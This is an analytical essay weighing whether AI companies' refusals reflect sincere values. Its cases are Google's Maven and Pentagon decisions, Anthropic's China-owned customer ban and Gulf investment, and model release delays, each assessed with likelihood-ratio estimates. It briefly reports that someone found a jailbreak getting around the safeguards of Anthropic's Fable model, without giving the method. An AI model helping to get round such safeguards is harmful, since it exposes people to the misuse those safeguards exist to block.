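In June 2018, Google gave up a military contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Most refusals by AI companies are too recent to show whether they will last, but Google's is old enough to compare what the company did under staff pressure with what it did after that pressure eased.

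### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage to help analysts identify targets. Google began working on it in late 2017 and kept its role secret by contracting through another company, ECS Federal. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) describes emails Google staff exchanged about the deal in September 2017. Aileen Black, who worked in defence sales, put the total at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She told colleagues to expect a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took that as a forecast of Google's own revenue, although Black may have meant the whole programme. She also connected Maven with the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion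 over ten years.

The people in this exchange worried about publicity. Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media" and urged colleagues to protect the company's positive image. Black thought the news would get out eventually and that the "buzz" might even help. Nobody objects to the work itself in the messages The Intercept quotes. But those messages are a leaked selection from a conversation that included sales and communications staff, so they are poor evidence of what executives thought in private.

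Google's work on Project Maven became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to abandon the project, according to HotHardware's *Controversial Google Project Maven Pentagon AI Drone Defense Contract*, and about a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. On 1 June she told them that Google would not renew it when it expired in March 2019.

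Greene was unusually frank about the reason. She said Google would not pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018) also wrote in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* that Google hoped "to head off a rebellion".

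### What continuing would have cost

If each resignation over Maven had cost Google $1 million in recruitment and delayed projects (an invented figure), ten resignations a year would have offset Google's known share of the contract, $10 million a year. About a dozen employees had already resigned.

The larger forecasts don't change this conclusion much. If Google had eventually earned $250 million a year from Maven at a profit margin of 20%, 50 departures a year would have wiped out the profit. If keeping Maven had also raised Google's chance of winning JEDI by 20 percentage points, that would have added $200 million a year in expected revenue. It would then have taken 90 departures a year, or just over 2% of the people who signed the letter.

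A profit-seeking company that took the threat of further resignations seriously would probably have dropped Maven too. If 90% of sincere companies and 75% of profit-seeking ones would have done so in Google's position, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and an observer who was 50% confident that Google was sincere should move to about 55%. The episode was much better evidence of the employees' values. The dozen who resigned gave up well-paid jobs at one of the world's most sought-after employers, which few people would do for a principle they didn't hold.

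This estimate leaves out the business Google could lose later because customers remember which suppliers have backed out. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of what it had done in 2018, and that some in the administration feared it would back out again. If Google's executives foresaw this, refusing cost more than the contract figures alone, and the ratio should be somewhat higher.

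### A pledge with room in it

Google published its AI Principles a few days after Greene's announcement. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technology with the "principal purpose or implementation" of causing or directly enabling injury to people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It kept the option of working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

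The words "principal purpose" left a gap that mattered more as AI became more general. A system that recognises vehicles for a drone operator has a fairly clear purpose, but a chatbot that answers questions about anything can help plan an attack even though its principal purpose is not to injure people.

Later in 2018, Google withdrew its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, saying it didn't align with the company's new principles, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. This is better evidence of Google's values than the Maven decision, because the principles were already in place and the contract was far larger. But Google would have had to beat Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, among others, so its expected loss was much less than $10 billion. Staff pressure may also have influenced the decision, since the employees who had just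 forced Google to back out of Maven were still there.

Google's break with Maven was also incomplete. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Walker said the arrangement had passed Google's internal ethics review, but he didn't say how much Google would earn from it. Google had stopped building image recognition for Maven but was still willing to rent out computing power for it, which recovered some of what the refusal had cost.

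### The removal of the pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its list of AI applications it would not pursue with a general commitment to weigh benefits against risks. Google explained the change in its announcement, *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, and said it believed that democracies should lead and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

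The last of these is a moral argument that a sincere person could accept. Someone who thinks authoritarian states will build AI weapons regardless may decide that refusing to help democracies is wrong. But Google never mentioned weapons in the announcement, or that it was withdrawing a promise about them. The 2018 principles already allowed a lot of national security work, so wanting to do such work doesn't by itself explain why Google dropped the ban on weapons.

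Critics focused on what replaced the ban. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) called the new wording on human rights "almost meaningless". In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi said the change set a dangerous precedent. The critics are right that the new rule is much harder to break, because Google itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The rule is also less useful to outsiders, because they can't easily catch the company breaking it.

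The timing of Google's reversal fits commercial explanations as well as moral ones. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. Google's competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all loosened their policies during 2024 to let American defence and intelligence agencies use their systems, according to Computer Weekly.

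### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

According to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days in January 2026 to accept contracts that permitted any lawful use. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini. He campaigned against such a deal there and resigned after Google signed it, so his essay gives one side of the dispute. He writes that senior managers kept assuring him that Google's leaders would never agree to those terms. He drafted a 25-page proposal for binding limits and sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff, but Turner never heard their verdict.

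More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Google signed a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, the day they sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The financial stakes were modest for Google. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026).

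The agreement states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to legal experts, these words don't bind the Pentagon. Common Dreams, citing The Information, reported that Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thought Google's terms were more permissive than OpenAI's, though he cautioned that the public had seen only parts of OpenAI's contract.

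Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the American military. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). By the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

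Staff opposition has continued. DeepMind workers in Britain voted in May to unionise, and Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google’s Pentagon Partnership* lists the return of the 2018 pledge among their demands. Biddle's (2026) *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* reports that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were leaving. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that Google has restored the pledge or narrowed the agreement.

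### Did Google change its mind, or did its staff lose their leverage?

One can reasonably argue that Google held a value in 2018 and later gave it up. Turner writes that DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on a promise that nobody would use its AI for military purposes. In 2018 DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google kept its own promise on its website for more than six years, long after newspapers lost interest in Maven. Hassabis then co-wrote the announcement that ended it, as one would expect of someone who had real convictions and reconsidered them.

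The other reading is that the employees held the value and the company went along with them only as long as it had to. This fits the beginning of the story better, because Google competed for Maven for five months, kept the deal quiet, and is not publicly known to have had doubts before its staff revolted.

It also fits what happened to the staff afterwards. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network in response to the protests, which made organising harder. Layoffs across the industry have also weakened employees, and she thinks companies hope AI will replace some engineers. In 2024 Google fired more than 50 people after a protest about its military ties, according to The Verge Today (2026). By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, so an engineer who quit Google on principle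 had fewer comparable employers to choose from.

The 2026 letter eventually collected about 1,000 signatures, compared with 4,000 in 2018, which also suggests that fewer employees objected. But Google had never announced the deal internally, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan, the Fortune reporter, that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter. The lower count may instead mean that fewer people knew about the deal or the letter.

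The number of signatures may also be a poor measure of employees' leverage. Turner judged that Google could ignore the departure of 100 research engineers but not that of a few people it couldn't replace. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who had publicly signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Turner infers from the lack of binding limits in Google's deal that Dean never threatened to resign over it. Dean left in August 2026 to found a company, and nothing public connects his departure to the Pentagon. If Turner is right about who has leverage, the 2018 revolt worked because Google feared losing some of its best people, and a petition alone would have achieved little in either year.

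Refusing had also become riskier by 2026. After Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products. A company with a real but limited objection to weapons work might have refused in 2018 and accepted under that threat. Google's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that it never had such an objection.

The removal of the pledge is more informative, because Google dropped it almost a year before the Pentagon set its deadline, when nobody was publicly threatening to punish the company for keeping it. Google may have sincerely changed its mind. Or it may have adopted the rule to satisfy its employees, in which case it had a strong reason to drop it at about that time, when their leverage had fallen and competitors were taking defence work. On balance, the second explanation fits more of the record, particularly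 Google's secrecy before the revolt and the lack of any explanation when it removed the weapons ban.

Bénabou and Tirole describe this kind of case, in which a company behaves well on behalf of its stakeholders. The refusal showed what Google would do while its staff had the power to harm the company if it did otherwise. It was therefore a fair guide to Google's behaviour in 2019, when the same people were still there and still organised, but a poor one by 2026. The layoffs and the closed mailing lists were better evidence of Google's next decision than the AI Principles were.

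### The drone contest

Google also turned down some military work in 2026 without announcing it. It submitted a successful proposal in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for controlling swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) drew on people briefed on the matter and on records indicating that Google withdrew after an internal ethics review. The official reason in those records was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

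Google gave no ethical reason, so this was not strictly a refusal, but it may be better evidence of the company's values than a refusal would have been. As in the signal-burying game, a company that hides a good deed can't expect much praise for it. Bloomberg's story appeared the day after Google signed the classified agreement, when a reputation for turning down weapons work would have been useful. If Google had arranged the story to gain that reputation, its spokesperson would probably have mentioned ethics.

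But secrecy removes only the reward for refusing. Google could still have been punished for accepting, because it knew from Maven that its staff might find out. Suppose Google had a one in five chance of winning the full $100 million prize, which made taking part worth $20 million before expenses. If taking part also carried a 10% risk of a staff revolt costing $300 million, the expected loss was $30 million. A company with no objection to drone swarms would then have withdrawn too, and would have had good reason to do it quietly.

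Google may also have meant what it said about resources. Still, the records are some evidence that an ethics review stopped a bid that was already succeeding, when no public campaign was demanding that Google withdraw. That makes the withdrawal stronger evidence than the Maven decision was that someone with authority at Google objects to building weapons. Google's choice was also stricter than that of Anthropic, which had entered a proposal in the same contest, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).

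The objection may have limited scope. Turner, who welcomed the withdrawal, pointed out that Google's reviewers could see what the drone contest was for. Under the April agreement, the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google how it uses Gemini on classified networks, so the reviewers may never learn of a use they would have rejected.

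## Anthropic and foreign money: Chinese-owned customers and Gulf investors

In the first week of September 2025, Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as an investor and barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude. It said the ban was needed to keep powerful AI from serving authoritarian governments, and in 2024 it had reportedly ruled out Saudi investment on national security grounds. Google reversed its policy after almost seven years, but Anthropic made both September decisions under the same leaders at almost the same time, which makes it easier to see how much the principle mattered to them.

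### The ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a country. The ban therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese parent, but not a Singaporean company with a 30% Chinese shareholder, unless that shareholder controls it in some other way.

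Anthropic's main stated reason was security. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, so products built with Claude could end up helping the Chinese military. Anthropic also gave a partly commercial reason. The same companies could improve their own AI by training it on Claude's outputs, a technique called *distillation*, and then compete with American and allied firms around the world.

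An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). In its February 2026 statement on the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic put the loss at "several hundred million dollars". Both figures come from the company, and neither specifies a period. Anthropic gave the second figure, which sounds larger, when it had a strong reason to stress its loyalty to the United States.

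Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Weiss Ratings investor newsletter *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. A loss of $200 million to $300 million a year would be 2% to 3% of that. The share was probably higher in September, because revenue was growing quickly. If annualized revenue was $5 billion then, the loss was 4% to 6%.

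The lost profit was smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic no longer had to pay for the computing power those customers used, or could sell it to someone else. The Financial Times also later found that some of the customers, including Ant Financial, had kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud providers and other workarounds, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*.

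On the other hand, the ban probably costs Anthropic more than it used to. By May 2026 the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, according to the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA 2026). If Chinese-owned customers would have added another 3%, the ban was costing about $1.4 billion a year. Anthropic has reportedly responded to the workarounds by improving its detection and closing accounts. This is better evidence of its values than the announcement, because few people would have noticed if it had stopped looking for violations. The evidence is still imperfect, since newspapers were by then investigating the gaps in enforcement.

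### What a profit-seeking company could have gained

One possible gain was favour in Washington. Anthropic's announcement urged AI companies to make sure their technology serves "US and allied strategic interests", which a company would also write if it only wanted federal contracts and friendly regulators. The Pentagon nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026, and that June the White House used export controls to restrict access to its latest model, as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in September 2025 that this would happen, so it is only weak evidence that they weren't hoping for favour.

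The ban also protected Anthropic's political arguments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China. The company also lobbies for controls on exports of advanced chips. Chipmakers bear most of the direct cost of those controls, while American AI developers benefit if their Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Before the ban, chipmakers could fairly have asked why they should give up Chinese customers when Anthropic was still selling to Chinese-owned ones. The ban removed this objection, and Anthropic gave up some of its own revenue for a policy it had mostly asked others to pay for.

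Anthropic may also have expected the government to make it ban Chinese-owned customers anyway. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its 2026 filing for a stock market listing that future American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. If Anthropic thought in 2025 that such rules were likely within months, it was giving up only a few months of revenue. But more than a year after the ban, the filing still described the rules as a possibility, so the ban probably cost more than that.

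### Harm to rivals as a hidden benefit

Refusing a customer can also harm a competitor. If a Chinese AI developer would have used Claude to build a better model, Anthropic gains by denying the developer access. Unlike a gain in reputation, this benefit doesn't depend on whether observers believe Anthropic is sincere.

If this benefit is *h*, a profit-seeking company refuses when *rb* + *h* > *C*. In the earlier example, the contract is worth $300 million, full belief in the company's sincerity is worth $200 million, and observers start out 30% confident that the company is sincere. Without *h*, only sincere companies refuse. If *h* is $150 million, some profit-seeking companies also refuse, and observers' confidence after a refusal falls from 100% to 75%. If *h* is above $240 million, all profit-seeking companies refuse, and a refusal is no evidence of sincerity.

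A company with a large enough *h* would refuse even in private, so a quiet refusal that comes to light later is poor evidence of values if the company expected it to weaken a competitor. Observers therefore need to ask who else would have used the product and for what, as well as who was watching.

In Anthropic's case, *h* was probably positive but well short of the lost revenue. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that Anthropic knew it would lose some business to rivals. A Chinese developer that couldn't use Claude could have distilled another company's model instead. Anthropic would then have lost a customer and still faced a competitor almost as strong as one that had distilled Claude. The rule is also broader than preventing distillation required, since Anthropic could have barred only AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned shops,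 banks and games studios.

The breadth doesn't rule out a wish to please Washington, and commercial and ethical motives are hard to separate here anyway. Someone who sincerely thinks Chinese AI endangers democracy wants Chinese developers to fall behind, and so does someone who merely competes with them.

A lawyer quoted in an AFP report on TRT World called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company. Other American developers also wanted government business and were exposed to distillation, yet none had taken this step. That weakly suggests the commercial case for the ban wasn't overwhelming, though Anthropic had more to gain from it than most because of its lobbying on chips.

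Suppose 70% of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would have imposed the ban and 35% of profit-seeking ones would have. These are guesses, based on the ban having cost Anthropic money but also having several plausible commercial benefits. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an observer who was 50% confident that Anthropic was sincere about this principle should become 67% confident.

### Gulf money, from 2024 to 2026

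Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi money when FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, was selling the 8% stake in Anthropic that it had bought for $500 million in 2021. CNBC reported on 22 March 2024 that the reason was national security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*. CNBC's information came from unnamed sources, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced the decision.

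Anthropic gave up almost nothing by this exclusion. The proceeds were going to FTX's customers, and Anthropic's founders could reject buyers but weren't involved in raising the money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Anthropic's bank balance would have been the same whoever bought the shares. The main risk was that an offended Saudi fund might refuse to invest later. A profit-seeking company could easily have accepted that risk to avoid a controversial shareholder, so the exclusion is very weak evidence of values.

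The refusal may also have been narrower than later accounts suggest. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially ruled out money from the whole Gulf region. But Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) reports that an investment firm from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) bought part of FTX's stake in Anthropic, and UAE Perspectives also dates the first Emirati investment to 2024.

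In July 2025, someone leaked a Slack message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic planned to seek Gulf investment. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without that money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He wanted the deals to be narrow and purely financial, so that investors wouldn't gain leverage over the company. But he admitted that the hope of more money in later rounds could give them some "soft power".

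Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* quotes Amodei's most direct remark about the principle, from a message to the whole company. He was "not thrilled", but thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for running a business. The message is better evidence of his reasoning than a press release would be, because its readers included people who might resign over the decision, and he told them plainly that the reason was money. It wasn't fully private, though, since a message sent that widely can easily leak.

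The investments followed quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported on 3 September that Anthropic had named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) as a "significant" investor, and QIA has since confirmed that it joined the next two rounds. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, co-led the February 2026 round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). The list of investors that GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund, published in May also includes MGX. MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026).

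| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Gulf funds taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | QIA and MGX |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | QIA and MGX |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | Set by the market | MGX |

MGX has close ties to the Emirati state. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, and one of its two founders is the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. By 19 November, MGX's stake in Anthropic had gained about $20 billion on paper. GIC's list includes no Saudi fund, but it covers only significant investors. Anthropic may therefore still be refusing Saudi money, even though it now accepts money from two of Saudi Arabia's neighbours.

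### How a reversal reveals a price

In the refusal model, a refusal sets a minimum of *C* − *rb* on a sincere company's own objection, *m*. If the company later accepts a larger offer for the same kind of work, *C* − *rb* for that second offer sets a maximum. For example, if a company turns down $100 million and then accepts $400 million, and the reward for refusing is worth $50 million both times, its objection is worth between $50 million and $350 million to it.

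A company that cared only about profit would also refuse the $100 million and accept the $400 million if refusing were worth $150 million to it. So a reversal shows that a company once had a principle only if the earlier refusal cost more than the company expected to gain from it. The Saudi exclusion can't show this because it cost almost nothing. The China ban might, if the lost profit was larger than all the benefits described above.

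The cost of refusing Gulf money is harder to estimate. The amount invested is a poor measure, because other investors might have supplied the same money on slightly worse terms. If Anthropic could have raised its $13 billion without Qatar only at a 1% lower valuation, it would have had to sell slightly more of the company, costing its existing owners about $130 million. At a 5% lower valuation, the cost would have been about $680 million. MGX's part in the February round was also a small share of the total. MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026).

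Refusing Gulf money in any one round might therefore have cost no more than the China ban did, but Amodei was thinking about many rounds. If Anthropic eventually needed $100 billion and had to accept valuations 5% lower to get it elsewhere, the cost would be about $5 billion. If it couldn't get the money elsewhere, it might fall behind OpenAI and Google for good. Anthropic kept to its principle at an expected cost of a few hundred million dollars a year, and abandoned it when its leaders thought the company's position at the frontier was at stake.

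This bracket is rough because the two decisions involved somewhat different principles. A Chinese-owned customer gets to use Claude, possibly for military purposes, while a Gulf investor gets profits and perhaps some influence, but not use of the model. Someone who dislikes authoritarian governments could reasonably object much more to the Chinese-owned customer, so *m* may have been higher for China, in addition to *C* being lower.

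### Had competition changed what refusing would achieve?

Amodei's defence was that Anthropic couldn't hold out alone. He described a race to the bottom in which AI companies gained an advantage by getting closer to the Gulf states, and wrote that he wished Anthropic weren't in that position. The timing supports him. OpenAI had announced a $500 billion data-centre project with Emirati state backing in January 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in the Middle East with President Trump in May. Refusing Gulf money helps to keep Gulf states out of frontier AI when no competitor takes it, but once competitors do, it mostly weakens the company that refuses. A sincere company could therefore have refused in 2024 and accepted in 2025 without changing its values.

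But the same argument would have justified keeping the Chinese customers. Anthropic expected some of them to move to its rivals, so the ban wouldn't keep American AI away from them either. Anthropic went ahead anyway, which suggests that futility alone wasn't enough to change its mind, and that the cost of refusing mattered more. The best reply is that the ban could still have some effect, because a Chinese company that loses Claude may have to use a worse model, whereas MGX could buy more of OpenAI or xAI, in which it also owns stakes.

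A second test is whether Anthropic kept taking Gulf money after its need for the money had eased. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. If Gulf funds had supplied a tenth of the total, without them Anthropic would still have had about $117 billion. Nobody could have been confident of this in July 2025, so it doesn't discredit the original decision. It counts more against the decisions in May and November 2026, when American investors were plainly eager to buy. Anthropic can respond that it may need every investor it has, because it has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's estimate.

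Amodei also promised that the investors wouldn't gain leverage, and formally they haven't. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its listing, sets out a structure in which the founders have 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. But investors could still have soft power, a concern Amodei himself raised. An investor that has joined three funding rounds and may join more can press its preferences without a vote, although a company with $131 billion in the bank can afford to ignore them.

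Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, argues that Anthropic's double standard suggests it is as calculating and ethically flexible as its competitors. He points to a May 2026 policy paper in which Anthropic warned about authoritarian AI without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. The omission is fair grounds for suspicion, because Anthropic benefits from being seen as an opponent of authoritarian governments while it takes their money. But Anthropic itself named Qatar as an investor, so it hasn't hidden that it takes such money. Biddle's comparison also leaves out Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which set it apart from other American developers even though it took Gulf money as OpenAI and xAI did.

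Accepting Gulf money should still lower an observer's confidence somewhat. Perhaps 70% of sincere companies would have taken it under the same competitive pressure, compared with 95% of profit-seeking ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.74. If the two decisions are independent evidence, multiplying this by the ratio of 2 for the China ban gives about 1.5, which would move an observer who started at 50% to about 60%. The observer should expect Anthropic's opposition to authoritarian governments to be least reliable when its leaders believe they would lose their place at the frontier by acting on it.

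## Models held back from release

An AI company that holds back a finished model gives up the revenue it would have earned from it. If the company gives an ethical reason, this is a refusal like Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, but outsiders have more trouble estimating the cost. They usually can't confirm that the model was ready to sell, and a company loses nothing by holding back a product that doesn't work yet. Most of these models also go on sale eventually, so the company loses only the revenue it would have earned in the meantime.

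Holding a model back can also be good advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release tells the public that the model is powerful. People may believe this without believing the company is sincere, so the gain works like *h*, the benefit of harming a rival.

### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and declined to release the full version. It said people could use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published a small version straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt.

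The critics were right that OpenAI gave up very little by delaying the full version of GPT-2. It was then a non-profit research lab with no commercial products, so it lost almost no revenue, and calling the model too dangerous to publish drew far more press coverage than a research paper normally would. A lab that didn't care about misuse could have done the same thing for the coverage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the delay is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was sincere. The delay also had little effect on who could get such a model. In August 2019, two graduate students announced that they had reproduced the full version for about $50,000 in computing costs.

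Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude. It used the model for safety research but didn't sell it, because it didn't want to speed up competition between AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023.

CSET treated this delay as a costly signal. It argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, and by accepting that it might lose revenue. CSET classed that loss as an installment cost, and thought Anthropic was trying to encourage careful norms in the industry rather than win a larger market share later. OpenAI evidently thought such praise mattered. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman had complained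 to Helen Toner that the CSET report favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. Toner had co-written the report while on OpenAI's board.

The expected cost of holding the model back in the summer of 2022 was probably tens of millions of dollars, plus some risk of losing the lead to a competitor. Anthropic had raised $580 million that April, so it had no urgent need for sales. The cost looks far larger in hindsight because ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users within two months, but Anthropic couldn't have expected that. OpenAI itself launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", and its staff were surprised by the response.

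The expected reward was small too, because hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew that Claude existed. The delay resembles the quiet refusals in the signal-burying game, except that Anthropic itself revealed it, in the same month that it began selling Claude. A company that planned from the start to reveal the delay would have expected some credit for it.

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, raised a different objection in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and said it outperformed GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Some had understood from people close to Anthropic that the company would avoid advancing the state of the art, and they felt misled. If the 2022 delay was an installment cost, Anthropic stopped paying it once it had a model good enough to lead the market.

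If 60% of sincere companies and 40% of profit-seeking ones would have held back the first Claude, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The 40% figure is fairly high because a small company with plenty of cash and an unfamiliar kind of product might have waited anyway.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it didn't plan to release the model to the general public. In testing, Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it could often write working attacks on them. Anthropic reasoned that criminals could use such a model to break into computers, and that the people who maintain important software should have time to find and repair the flaws first.

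Anthropic provided access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. About 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay five times the price of Opus, its best model on general sale. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

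The general public waited about two months. Anthropic then released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse, as Ben Thompson recounts in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*. So Anthropic gave up roughly two months of general sales of its best model, minus any revenue from Glasswing participants.

Shortly after the release, someone found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the demonstration it saw had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

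Thompson asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that was doing what Anthropic seemed to want. One possible answer is that Anthropic feared unrestricted access and thought safeguards that stop most misuse were good enough. But the episode shows that Anthropic was willing to sell a closely related model and accept some risk that people would get around its safeguards.

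### Danger, capacity or positioning

Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic may have thought the model was too dangerous for general use. The company may have lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model. Or it may have expected to profit from being known for having a model too powerful to sell.

A shortage of computing capacity would lower the cost of holding Mythos back. Suppose Anthropic's chips are fully booked and earn $300 million a month running older models, and would earn $350 million a month running Mythos. Holding Mythos back for two months would then cost Anthropic $100 million, rather than the full $700 million Mythos could have brought in. The high price for Glasswing participants is some evidence that Mythos used a lot of computing power, though a company can also charge more because its product is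 better.

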